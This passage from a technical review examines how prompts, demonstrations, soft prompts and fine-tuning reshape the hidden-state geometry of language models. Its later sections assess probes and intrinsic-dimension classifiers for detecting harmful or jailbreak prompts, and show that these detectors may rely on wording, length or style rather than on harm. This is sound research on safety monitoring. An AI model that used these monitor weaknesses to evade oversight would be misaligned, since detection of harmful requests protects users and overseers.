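The two studies seem to disagree about separation, since Kirsanov and colleagues found that demonstrations clearly raise last-token capacity. Their different measures can explain this. A classifier's accuracy has little room to rise once most points lie on the correct side, whereas capacity keeps growing as the difference between the groups increases relative to other variation. The comparison prompts also differ. Yang and colleagues give the query-only example "I like this movie. Sentiment:", which contains no instruction and corresponds to the control prompt in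 the other study. Their results explain how demonstrations help, but don't show how well an instruction aligns hidden states with the readout. Kirsanov and colleagues studied an instruction, but they inferred its better alignment from high accuracy at lower capacity rather than measuring it.

### Tasks that the prompt does not mention

Because every sentence has three labels, Kirsanov and colleagues could also prompt for one task and measure capacity for another. In the sentence averages, demonstrations of topic classification improved the separation of sentiments, though less than demonstrations of sentiment did. Seeing similar sentences seems to improve the representation of several properties at once.

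At the last token, demonstrations of another task raised capacity in the earlier layers and lowered it in the later ones, and more demonstrations strengthened both effects. Capacity for the requested task rose from about layer 12 and stayed high. The model therefore seems to lose some separation of properties it will not report as it computes the answer. The difference came from how the category clouds lay relative to one another, since the clouds spread in fewer directions for requested and unrequested tasks alike.

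They also tested soft prompts, which are short lists of vectors placed before the embeddings of the text. Training adjusts these vectors to improve the answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Soft prompts of 1 to 20 vectors consistently gave more accurate answers than demonstrations did, and their length made no clear difference.

Trained soft prompts did not produce the peak around layer 12 in the sentence averages. Their effects began in later layers, where they raised capacity for the trained task and sharply reduced it for the others. Last-token capacity was higher than with the instruction but lower than with demonstrations, even though soft prompts were the most accurate of the three methods. This is further evidence that separation alone does not determine accuracy. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that the training mainly improved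 the match between the hidden states and the readout.

### Similar accuracy, different clusters

Fine-tuning also optimises the answers, but by changing the weights. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues compared it with demonstrations on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects and the answers A to D. On the full test set, Llama-3-8B answered 62.1% correctly without demonstrations, 65.1% with five, and 64.8% without demonstrations after fine-tuning. The gain from demonstrations is much smaller than Llama-2-70B's gain on classification tasks. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question already lists the permitted answers.

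They applied density-peak clustering to the last-token cloud at each layer and compared the clusters with the subjects and with the correct letters. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of points that are together in both groupings or apart in both, and corrects for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Llama-3-8B | Five demonstrations | Fine-tuned, no demonstrations |
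|---|---|---|
| Early layers: match with subjects | Up to 0.82 | Low, similar to the base model without demonstrations |
| Later layers: match with answers | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |

Two models with nearly equal accuracy can have very different clusters. With demonstrations, the clusters match the answers poorly, but the answer letters may still be separable. Doimo and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can separate the answers even if the points form no distinct density peaks, because many points may lie close to the boundary. In Llama-3-70B, which is more accurate, the index for answers was 0.35 to 0.40 with demonstrations and about 0.45 after fine-tuning, so the contrast in the later layers may be partly a feature of smaller models.

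The early subject clusters should be interpreted with more caution because the demonstrations came from a set with only five examples per subject. If each prompt took its demonstrations from the subject of its own question, as is usual for MMLU, all five-demonstration prompts in a subject contained the same five examples. Their last tokens could then cluster because of shared text, just as prompts from one template can. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clusters matched the subjects more closely and did so in earlier layers. This fits the shared-text explanation, but it also fits the researchers' view that the model recognises subjects sooner with more context.

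Despite this uncertainty, the profile resembles what Kirsanov and colleagues found at the last token for tasks that the prompt did not request. An MMLU prompt does not ask for the question's subject either, and demonstrations make the subject stand out in the early layers before it fades. Kirsanov and colleagues spread their demonstrations over all the categories, so shared examples cannot explain their result in the same way.

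### A conflict over intrinsic dimension

Doimo and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension (ID). In Llama-3-8B, the ID peak near layer 16 was about 14 without demonstrations, 16.5 with five, and 21 after fine-tuning. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, instead found that demonstrations raised ID more than fine-tuning did. They used four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and eight datasets, and averaged the estimates over layers. Five demonstrations raised the average ID by about 13 compared with the query alone, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.6.

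Both studies included Llama-3-8B and MMLU, and the order differed there too, so neither the model nor the benchmark can be the whole explanation. Several choices in the design differ:

| | Doimo and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Source of demonstrations | A set with five examples per subject | Random draws from 1,000 training examples |
| Neighbours used for the estimate | 16th and 32nd | 1st and 2nd |
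| Fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B | 1,439 examples, six passes | 1,000 examples, four passes |
| Higher ID | Fine-tuning | Five demonstrations |

The intrinsic dimension estimate could depend heavily on where the examples come from. If every prompt contains its own random examples, the last token's hidden state can vary with the examples as well as with the question, which adds directions of variation. If all the prompts in a subject share the same examples, most of this extra variation disappears among neighbours from that subject. Doimo and colleagues had at least 100 questions per subject, so a point's 32 nearest neighbours could all come from its own subject, and the estimate would then be local in Osman and colleagues' terms.

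The length of fine-tuning probably contributes too. Janapati and Ji tracked ID over 15 passes through the data and found that it sometimes fell at first but generally rose later, so more training would bring their result closer to the other study's. A researcher could separate these causes by giving one model the same questions with fixed and with random demonstrations and applying the same estimator to both.

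Janapati and Ji also found that ID rose until around 5 to 10 demonstrations, then levelled off or fell. They suspected this was because prompts with more demonstrations shared more examples, but the same pattern appeared when they never reused an example across prompts. They suggest instead that more demonstrations make the task clearer, which makes the representations of different inputs more alike. In five of six experiments, the number of demonstrations that gave the highest ID also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy.

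This link does not extend to fine-tuning. On average across the four models, fine-tuning was the most accurate method on all eight datasets. It reached 94.4% on film review sentiment, compared with 83.2% for ten demonstrations, although its ID stayed close to that of the query alone. A higher ID therefore does not indicate that a model has understood the task better.

### Whether there is one representation of the task

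Capacity and ID describe how a model arranges inputs under a prompt. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked instead for a representation of the task itself. They used function vectors, which summarise what a few attention heads contribute at the last token when the model performs a task. The capital-city prompts at the start of this section come from their study of 50 simple tasks, mainly in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

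To build a function vector, they first average each head's output over prompts that the model answers correctly. They then insert this average, $\bar{a}$, into a run with an uninformative prompt $\tilde{p}$ and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{effect} = \Pr(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}) - \Pr(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

The uninformative prompt contains demonstrations with shuffled labels or, when testing instructions, either unrelated text or an instruction for another task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 attention heads with the largest effects. The researchers add it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network and check whether the model then performs the task.

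Vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the mechanisms for instructions and demonstrations overlap only partly, and most of the top 20 heads for each were different. The two sets shared 7 heads in the Llama-3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in the Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion. Even 4 is more than chance would predict, because the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

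Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from making a larger change. Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads selected under one kind of prompt with the outputs recorded under the other. Heads selected with instructions were generally more useful for building a demonstration vector than heads selected with demonstrations were for building an instruction vector. The team takes this as evidence that learning from demonstrations is more basic to language models, while following instructions depends more on later training. In the OLMo-2 models, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected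 ones.

These results fit Kirsanov and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of prompt work differently, but the two methods measure different things. A function vector is the same for every input to a task. If we add a vector $v$ to every hidden state just before the readout, and ignore the final normalisation, the score of each token $t$ changes by $E_t \cdot v$ whatever the input. This could raise the scores of all the category names above those of other words, improving accuracy without changing the distances between inputs. Capacity depends on how the inputs lie relative to one another. Two prompts could therefore have different function vectors and the same arrangement of inputs, or the reverse. The studies also have few models in common. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Kirsanov and colleagues' main model, the instruction vector had little effect, perhaps because of the layer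 where it was added.

Davidson and colleagues did not find a common representation with their method, but they acknowledge that this does not prove none exists. Later layers are the most promising place to look because, among the heads selected with both kinds of prompt, those in later layers had more similar average outputs under instructions and demonstrations.

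## How changing the instruction moves the representation

When a model reads the same stories under two different questions, it produces two clouds of last-token representations. Each story has one point in each cloud, and Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte used these pairs to study what kind of map carries one cloud onto the other. Some maps only shift or rotate a cloud, while others change which stories lie close together.

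The experiments used six open-weight models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The three language models received the 1,920 emotional stories, 1,440 passages in six writing styles, and 1,247 texts containing numbers. The three vision-language models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B), which take an image along with the text, received 1,600 emotional images, 1,920 images of scenes in different artistic styles, and 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes.

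Changing the question barely moved the hidden states in the early layers. For the same stimulus, the squared distance between the states under the two questions was between 0.0001 and 0.01 of their squared length. This ratio grew almost steadily with depth and reached 0.1 to 1 in the last layers. The largest changes came from replacing an irrelevant question, such as "What is the capital of France?", with one about the stimulus. The smallest came from switching between two yes-or-no questions about the same attribute, such as whether a text expresses joy and whether it expresses sadness.

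### Five kinds of map

Let $x$ be a stimulus's hidden state under the first prompt, written as a row of numbers, and let $f(x)$ be the predicted state under the second. The five classes of map are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{translation:} \quad & f(x) = x + b\\
\text{rotation and uniform scaling:} \quad & f(x) = b + c\,(x-a)\,Q\\
\text{rotation and axis-wise scaling:} \quad & f(x) = b + (x-a)\,Q D\\
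\text{affine:} \quad & f(x) = b + (x-a)\,M\\
\text{nonlinear:} \quad & f(x) = b + g(x-a)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are vectors, $c$ is a positive number, and $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. $D$ stretches each axis by its own factor, $M$ is any matrix, and $g$ is a small neural network. In principle, each class contains the one before it. The parameters are the same for every stimulus, so a map's output for Devon's story depends only on that story's hidden state.

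Four invented stories, plotted as points in two dimensions, show what each class can do. Under the topic question, the first coordinate is 0 for education and 2 for career, and the second is 0 for sadness and 1 for joy. The last column gives the silhouette score for emotion.

| Map | Sad, education | Sad, career | Joyful, education | Joyful, career | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | −0.19 |
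| Translation by (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | (5, 2) | −0.19 |
| Quarter turn, then doubling | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 4) | −0.19 |
| First axis halved, second tripled | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 0.68 |
| Affine: $(x_1, x_2) \to (x_1+x_2,\ x_2)$ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | −0.08 |
| Nonlinear: $(x_1, x_2) \to (x_1,\ x_1x_2)$ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | −0.27 |

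At first, each story's nearest neighbour shares its topic. Translation, rotation and doubling keep that arrangement, but stretching the emotion axis and shrinking the topic axis makes each story's nearest neighbour one that shares its emotion. Axis-wise scaling takes each new coordinate from a different direction in the old cloud, and these directions are all perpendicular to each other. An affine map can also use directions that aren't perpendicular, such as (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the example, which are 45 degrees apart. The nonlinear map separates the emotions only for career stories. No affine map can do that here, because it always turns a rectangle into a parallelogram or flattens it.

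### Fitting the maps

The best translation is the difference between the two clouds' means, $b = \mu^B - \mu^A$. This is how Stolfo and colleagues compute a steering vector, except that here both prompts contain a question. For the other maps, Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte first subtracted each cloud's mean, leaving the centred tables $\tilde X^A$ and $\tilde X^B$ with one row per stimulus. Finding the best rotation is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

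$$\tilde X^{A\top}\tilde X^{B} = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad Q = UV^\top, \qquad c = \frac{\langle \tilde X^{A}Q,\ \tilde X^{B}\rangle}{\|\tilde X^{A}\|^2}$$

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. $Q$ is the product of the two rotations, without the stretch $\Sigma$. The axis-wise class keeps $Q$ and fits a separate factor to each axis. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, fits the affine map. The nonlinear map is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

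In a model with 4,096 coordinates, $M$ has almost 17 million entries, but only 1,536 stories are available for fitting when a fifth of them are set aside. A map that flexible could fit those stories almost perfectly without having learned anything general. The researchers therefore scored every map on the stories they had set aside and repeated this for each fifth of the data. The score is the share of the change that the map explains:

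$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i^B - f(x_i^A)\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i^B - x_i^A\|^2}$$

Suppose that the emotion question puts the four invented stories, in the order of the table, at (3, 1), (4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 4). The squared changes add up to 46. Translating the cloud by the mean shift, (2.5, 2), leaves squared errors that add up to 5, so translation explains 41/46, or 89%, of the change. The best rotation and uniform scaling leave the cloud unchanged, so they explain nothing more. Axis-wise scaling explains the remaining 11%. The silhouette for emotion is still −0.19 after the translation and reaches 0.68 only after the axis-wise scaling, so a map can explain most of the movement without explaining any of the regrouping.

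### How much each map explains

The real clouds show a similar contrast. Translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in the early layers. Affine maps added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and nonlinear maps each added little. This order was the same in all six groups of prompt pairs. Most of what the richer maps added came in the middle and late layers.

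OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in its early layers than Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B did. The researchers interpret this as a more distributed encoding of the prompt, but OPT also differs from the other two models in tuning and prompt layout, so the cause is uncertain. Among the vision-language models, BLIP-2 relied most on translation in the late layers.

Only the more flexible maps brought the groups into line with the second question. Axis-wise scaling somewhat improved the silhouette score and the match with the target distances. Affine maps nearly recovered the geometry of the second prompt, and nonlinear maps did best, though their gain over affine maps was small. That gain is only a lower bound on what a nonlinear map could achieve, because the predictions of the nonlinear maps tested can vary in at most 512 directions, fewer than a fitted affine map can use.

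An affine map's only input is the hidden state from the topic question, so if the mapped states group by emotion, the original states must already have contained the emotion in some form. The map can produce this grouping by enlarging a direction with little variance until it dominates the distances, as in the invented example. The fitted map describes how two separate runs of the model relate, but the model itself never turns one hidden state into the other, since it computes each from its own prompt.

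Some of the fitted change was specific to the wording or the data. In Llama, maps fitted to a rephrased emotion question predicted the hidden states for the original question almost as well as maps fitted to the original itself, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA, maps fitted to rephrased questions about artistic style did nearly as well only in the deeper layers. Llama's maps transferred better from the writing-style passages to the emotional stories than the reverse.

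*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) provides independent evidence that relations within a cloud can survive a change of context. The study tested models including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B on sentences that used the numbers 1 to 9 to express quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order. After the researchers aligned the contexts with the best shift, rotation and uniform scaling, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. In a version of Qwen trained on mathematics, the main directions of one context usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. The numbers therefore kept much the same arrangement but varied along different directions. The study used only nine numbers, and sentences rather than instructions, but it suggests that rotation can matter even where translation explains most of the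 total change.

### Putting the mapped state back into the model

To test whether these maps affect behaviour, Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model on new stimuli with the first prompt, stopped at one layer, replaced the last token's hidden state with its mapped version, and let the model continue to its answer. They scored whether the answer addressed the second question and whether it was correct. As an upper limit, they used a direct swap, which replaces the hidden state with the actual one from the second prompt.

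Translation alone made the models answer the second question more often and more accurately. Each richer class of map improved on the one before and came closer to the results of the direct swap. The clearest gap was between translation and the other classes.

In some examples from LLaVA, the first prompt was "Are there people in this image?" and the second was "How many people are in this image?" A translation at layer 22 of 28 changed all five "yes" answers to numbers. Four of these (two, five, four and one) matched the direct swap, but in the fifth case the translation gave "two" and the direct swap gave 10. Two "no" answers did not change.

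When the first prompt was "What is the capital of France?", the unmodified answer was always "Paris". Translation changed it to "two" for nearly every image, even though the images showed different numbers of people. The affine map and rotation with uniform scaling each gave the same count as the direct swap for five of the seven images.

A translation shifts every image's state by the same amount, so it can change the type of answer but cannot add information about a particular image. The states for the first question about people probably already varied with the number of people in a way that later layers could use. Under the question about France, the states seem to have carried some of this information in other directions, and the rotation made it usable. The same maps do not work equally well in every model. In examples from Qwen3-VL-8B, translation often left the answer at "yes, there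 are people", while affine maps produced a count.

The experiments cover only zero-shot prompts, which contain no demonstrations. They replace the representation at one position in one layer, so the rest of the first prompt can still influence the answer.

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced states over a range of layers instead. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B the same multiple-choice questions, asking for either the correct options or the incorrect ones, and ended each prompt with a special token the models had never seen in training. The token's hidden states under the two instructions separated most clearly in the middle layers. With randomly shuffled instruction labels, the separation stayed low throughout. Swapping the states in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen, or 21 to 40 of GLM, changed the answers.

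Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points in all eight comparisons, whichever instruction the state came from. If the state had carried the whole instruction, a model asked for correct options should have started choosing incorrect ones, and its accuracy should have fallen sharply. The swap therefore shows that the hidden states affect the answer, but the models seem to have kept following the instruction in the text, which later tokens could still attend to.

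### What distances cannot detect

A translation adds the same vector to every point, so it cancels out of every difference:

$$\|(x_i + b) - (x_j + b)\| = \|x_i - x_j\|$$

Translating a cloud preserves the distances between its points, so no measure based on those distances can detect the change. Rotation also preserves them. Uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, which cancels in the silhouette score and in the distance ratios behind TwoNN and GRIDE, so the score and the intrinsic dimension estimate stay the same. The rank order in a dissimilarity matrix does not change either. In the example with the capital of France, the silhouette score is the same in all three cases, but the answers are "Paris" before any change, "two" after the translation and mostly correct counts after the rotation.

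Other measures are insensitive to different changes. A linear probe, for example, scores a point $x$ with $w \cdot x + c$. If every point moves by $b$, a new probe with the constant $c - w \cdot b$ gives the same scores. More generally, a new probe with adjusted weights and constant can give the same scores after any invertible affine map.

| Change to the cloud | Silhouette, distance ranks, intrinsic dimension estimate | Linear separability | Manifold capacity |
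|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Same | Same | Can change |
| Rotation about the origin, uniform scaling | Same | Same | Same |
| Axis-wise scaling or affine map, no direction flattened | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Nonlinear map | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Capacity changes when a cloud of hidden states is translated, because the boundary separating the classes must pass through the origin. The other measures do not change, but a researcher can detect a translation by comparing the means of the two prompts' clouds or by analysing both clouds together. Two prompts with equal silhouette scores may therefore have hidden states that differ by a shift that changes the answer. If the scores differ, the difference reflects only the part of the change that alters the cloud's shape, which may be a small part of the total.

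### Dates that change shape with the question

Some changes of instruction may require more than an affine map. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models three sentences such as "Alice was born on the 16th of May", each with a different name and date, followed by an unfinished sentence. Depending on its wording, the models had to complete it by naming which of the three people came first, was born in a given season, or was born in a warm or cold month. The date, season or temperature for the correct name served as the label.

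Their method tests whether the hidden states contain a proposed shape. For a circle, they number the days of the year from 0 to 1 and set the target distance between days $y_i$ and $y_j$ to

$$d_{ij} = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\ 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|$$

This puts 31 December next to 1 January, whereas on a straight line they would be as far apart as possible. The method then finds a linear map $W$ from the hidden states to three dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as it can. The remaining error on new prompts is the stress:

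$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i - x_j)\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

In all five instruction-tuned models, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters, a circle best fitted the hidden states at the last token of the prompt when the question was who came first, and separate clusters fitted best when it was about seasons. The question comes after the dates, so it cannot have affected the hidden states at the dates, and the models must have produced the new arrangement later in the prompt.

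An affine map can turn a circle into an ellipse or a line, but not into four separate points. This does not prove that the change between the two questions is nonlinear, because the method only fits a three-dimensional projection to the chosen labels, and the labels changed with the question. The hidden states could contain both a circle of dates and clusters of seasons under both questions, in different directions. Testing the date labels on the season prompts, or fitting the five classes of map to the same paired prompts, would help show whether the change is nonlinear.

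The differences in fit were also small. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the stress for dates was about 0.10 for a circle, 0.12 for a semicircle and 0.16 for a line. With only two labels, warm and cold, almost any shape fits equally well, so Tiblias and colleagues advise using simpler probes in that case. When the prompts gave times of day instead of dates, the representations in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct formed a clear circle where the time appeared but had no recognisable structure at the end of the prompt.

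The intervention is stronger evidence that Llama uses the original circle than that it uses the reshaped version. Adding noise at the date token in the first layer, within the two dimensions that held the circle, lowered Llama's accuracy. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The noise in the circle's dimensions also disrupted structures at later tokens, including the last token of the prompt. Because the noise damaged the dates first, the experiment doesn't establish whether accuracy fell because of that damage or the disrupted structure at the last token.

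### Probes that find no consistent effect

If an instruction rearranges hidden states to suit its task, a relevant instruction should make the correct labels easier to predict from them than an irrelevant one. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested this in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with datasets for toxicity, sentiment, topic and whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each text without a prompt, with five prompts for each task, and with five prompts made of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?". For each version, they trained a new linear probe to predict the labels from the hidden states, most of which were averages over tokens.

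Relevant prompts had no reliable advantage. On toxicity and film reviews, BERT's probes generally improved with any prompt, including random words, while GPT-2's got worse. RoBERTa's results depended on the dataset. On topic classification, even relevant prompts did not significantly improve BERT's probes.

One of their checks shows that such probes miss a uniform shift. They embedded the text and the instruction separately and averaged the two embeddings, which moves every text by the same amount. Probe scores for toxicity in BERT's last layer stayed between 60.47 and 60.49, whichever prompt they used. More generally, a probe retrained for each prompt can undo most affine changes, and Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that affine maps account for most of a prompt's effect. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

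That cannot be the whole explanation, because a second measure, based on clustering, can detect some affine changes and also showed no consistent advantage for relevant prompts. The choice of position probably matters too. Kirsanov and colleagues found that an instruction barely changed averages over the sentence but separated the categories better at the last token. The probing study also used older, much smaller models, with at most a few hundred million parameters and no instruction tuning. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy suggest that such models may not have had enough training to benefit from prompts, so their result may not apply to models that follow instructions well.

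## Which instructions a model keeps apart

When each point in a cloud represents a different instruction, the labels describe the instructions. Researchers have looked for four distinctions of this kind in hidden states: whether the model will follow the instruction, whether a request is harmful, whether a piece of text is an instruction or only data, and whether a system prompt assigns an identity.

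The labels "harmful" and "harmless" are harder to isolate than the emotions in Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte's balanced set of stories. Harmful requests often come from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and the two datasets may differ in length, vocabulary or template. A classifier could separate the groups using any one of these differences, so a high score is weak evidence that it detects harmfulness unless there is a suitable comparison.

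### Instructions that the model will follow

*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) tests if a model's hidden states predict whether the model follows an instruction. The paper pairs each of 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, with each of five types of instruction that a program can check: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a set number of times, leave placeholders, or end with a given sentence. The task therefore does not reveal the type of instruction.

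They took the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the response would comply. They report the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. They tested the probe on new tasks and, separately, on a type of instruction missing from its training data. They also added a multiple of the probe's direction to hidden states in the last layer to see whether compliance improved.

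| Model | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new instruction types | Compliance, unchanged | Compliance, probe direction | Compliance, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61% | 65% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71% | 74% | 63% |

The AUROC values come from layer 14 of 32, or layer 16 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Later layers gave similar or slightly lower values for new tasks, except in Phi-3-mini, where the AUROC fell to 0.65 in the last layer. For new types of instruction, the probe was close to chance at every layer tested. Using 25 types with 20 tasks each did not help. Heo and colleagues conclude that there is no general direction for compliance and that each type of instruction may have its own geometry.

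Both AUROC columns also fit another explanation, that the probe predicts compliance just by recognising the type of instruction. A model may follow some types more often than others, and the probe seems to have learned from all five types together. If a model followed one type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, with equally many prompts of each, a probe that detected only the type would have an AUROC of 0.81, but within a new type it would do no better than chance. Phi-3-mini, which has the highest AUROC for new tasks, followed the keyword-frequency instruction every time. Computing the AUROC for new tasks within each type would show whether the probe detects anything besides the type.

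Types of instruction are probably easy to recognise from a model's hidden representations. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified an instruction's task from its hidden representation with over 98% accuracy. The representations clustered by task in both base models and models with further training, so instruction tuning does not create the clusters. But instructions for different tasks also use different words, which could be enough to separate them.

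The steering results are better evidence that the direction affects behaviour, though the effect is small. Steering along the probe's direction raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, while steering along random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model and type of instruction, and they trained the probe on the same prompts that they steered. They report slightly worse results with separate test prompts.

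The researchers also changed 20 prompts that forbade certain keywords and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting shift in the hidden state and the probe's direction. In the two Llama models, rewording a prompt produced shifts more closely aligned with that direction than simplifying the instruction or choosing a more familiar task did. The researchers suggest this is why small changes in wording can affect compliance. The comparison would be more convincing if the rewordings that moved a state towards the "success" side also led to more successful answers.

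### How easily other groups separate

A boundary between harmful and harmless requests is less remarkable if most groups of text are separable. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 open models with 124 million to 24 billion parameters. They collected last-token states at every layer for abstracts from six scientific fields. For each pair of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin. In the later layers, most of the 15 pairs were perfectly separable. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering.

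To test whether technical vocabulary explained this, they masked the rarest words and then progressively more common ones. In the final layers of Mistral Small 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable after 10% masking. The other pairs remained largely separable up to 50 or 60% masking. The boundaries between most fields therefore don't depend on a few technical terms, although the remaining words could differ in frequency.

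Separability also depends on the number of points. The researchers excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts to avoid clouds with fewer points than coordinates. By Cover's theorem, however, random labels usually remain separable until there are about twice as many points as coordinates. For Mistral Small 3, which has 5,120 coordinates, that limit is about 10,240 points. Two fields with slightly more than 4,000 abstracts each would fall below it, while two fields at the study's maximum of 20,000 each would have 40,000 points, far above it. Larger models separated the fields better, but they also had more coordinates, which makes any labels easier to separate.

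Saglam and colleagues also gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning, so neither the questions' subject nor their source could explain a difference. The two sets of hidden states became perfectly separable within a few layers, but almost any added sentence could have this effect. If 15 extra tokens shift every hidden state in roughly the same direction, a flat boundary can separate the two sets. A control with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how much of the separation comes from the instruction's meaning. In a preliminary test, adding the average difference between the two sets to the final token's hidden state led the model to reason step by step, so the difference contains at least some of the instruction's effect.

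### Harmful and harmless requests

The same study used WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests in both plain and deliberately misleading forms. In the final layer, plain harmful requests were well separated from plain harmless ones, while the misleading versions overlapped more. A small neural network trained on the final hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned test prompts to the four groups with 94% accuracy and distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.98.

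This network had six layers, so its accuracy does not show that a flat boundary would be enough. Drawing all four groups from one dataset avoids comparing two sources, but the groups may still differ in ways specific to that dataset. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about harmful prompts depend on WildJailbreak alone.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful requests performed poorly on data unlike their training data. Simple classifiers based on short sequences of words did about as well as the probes. After controlled experiments with cleaned datasets, Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and patterns in how instructions are phrased. Harmful and harmless requests can therefore be separated in the hidden states because of their wording rather than their harmfulness.

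### A classifier based on dimension

Viswanathan and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. Its input was the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the cloud formed by each prompt's tokens, estimated at every layer of Llama-3-8B. They tested it on three public datasets, with 3,000 prompts of each kind, each 500 to 1,000 tokens long. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to recognise unsafe requests, and with a profile of the entropy of the predictions that Llama-3-8B would make from each layer.

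| Dataset | ID profile | Entropy profile | Llama Guard 3 | ID profile, 100–200 tokens | ID profile, 400–500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 79% | 91% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 60% | 68% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 89% | 88% |

The accuracies of 90 to 94% do not show that the model represents harmfulness. The ID profile describes only how the tokens of a text spread out, which depends on features such as repetition and coherence. It cannot contain a direction that stands for harm, because moving or rotating the whole cloud of tokens leaves its ID unchanged. ID is also related to surprisal, so the classifier may be detecting how predictable a text is.

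The malicious examples in the Attack dataset are prompts, but the benign examples come from the Pile, a general collection of text. A classifier could therefore do well on Attack by distinguishing prompts from ordinary documents. The other two datasets don't have this problem because they include benign prompts.

In the Jailbreak dataset, the classifier may be relying partly on prompt length. Accuracy was 92% for prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens but only 59 to 68% within each 100-token band from 100 to 500. Short prompts give unreliable ID estimates, but the classifier was still much more accurate on short prompts in the other datasets. If malicious and benign prompts tend to differ in length within the 500 to 1,000 range, length could help the classifier by changing the ID estimate. It would help much less within a narrow band. Training a classifier on prompt length alone would test this.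 In the other two datasets, accuracy was 97% between 500 and 600 tokens, so length is unlikely to be the main cue there.

Classifiers trained on one dataset also worked on others, especially when trained on Malicious or Attack. The malicious prompts therefore seem to share something across datasets, but it might be a writing style. Matching the benign prompts to the malicious ones in style and length would help show whether it is.

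### Harmfulness and refusal

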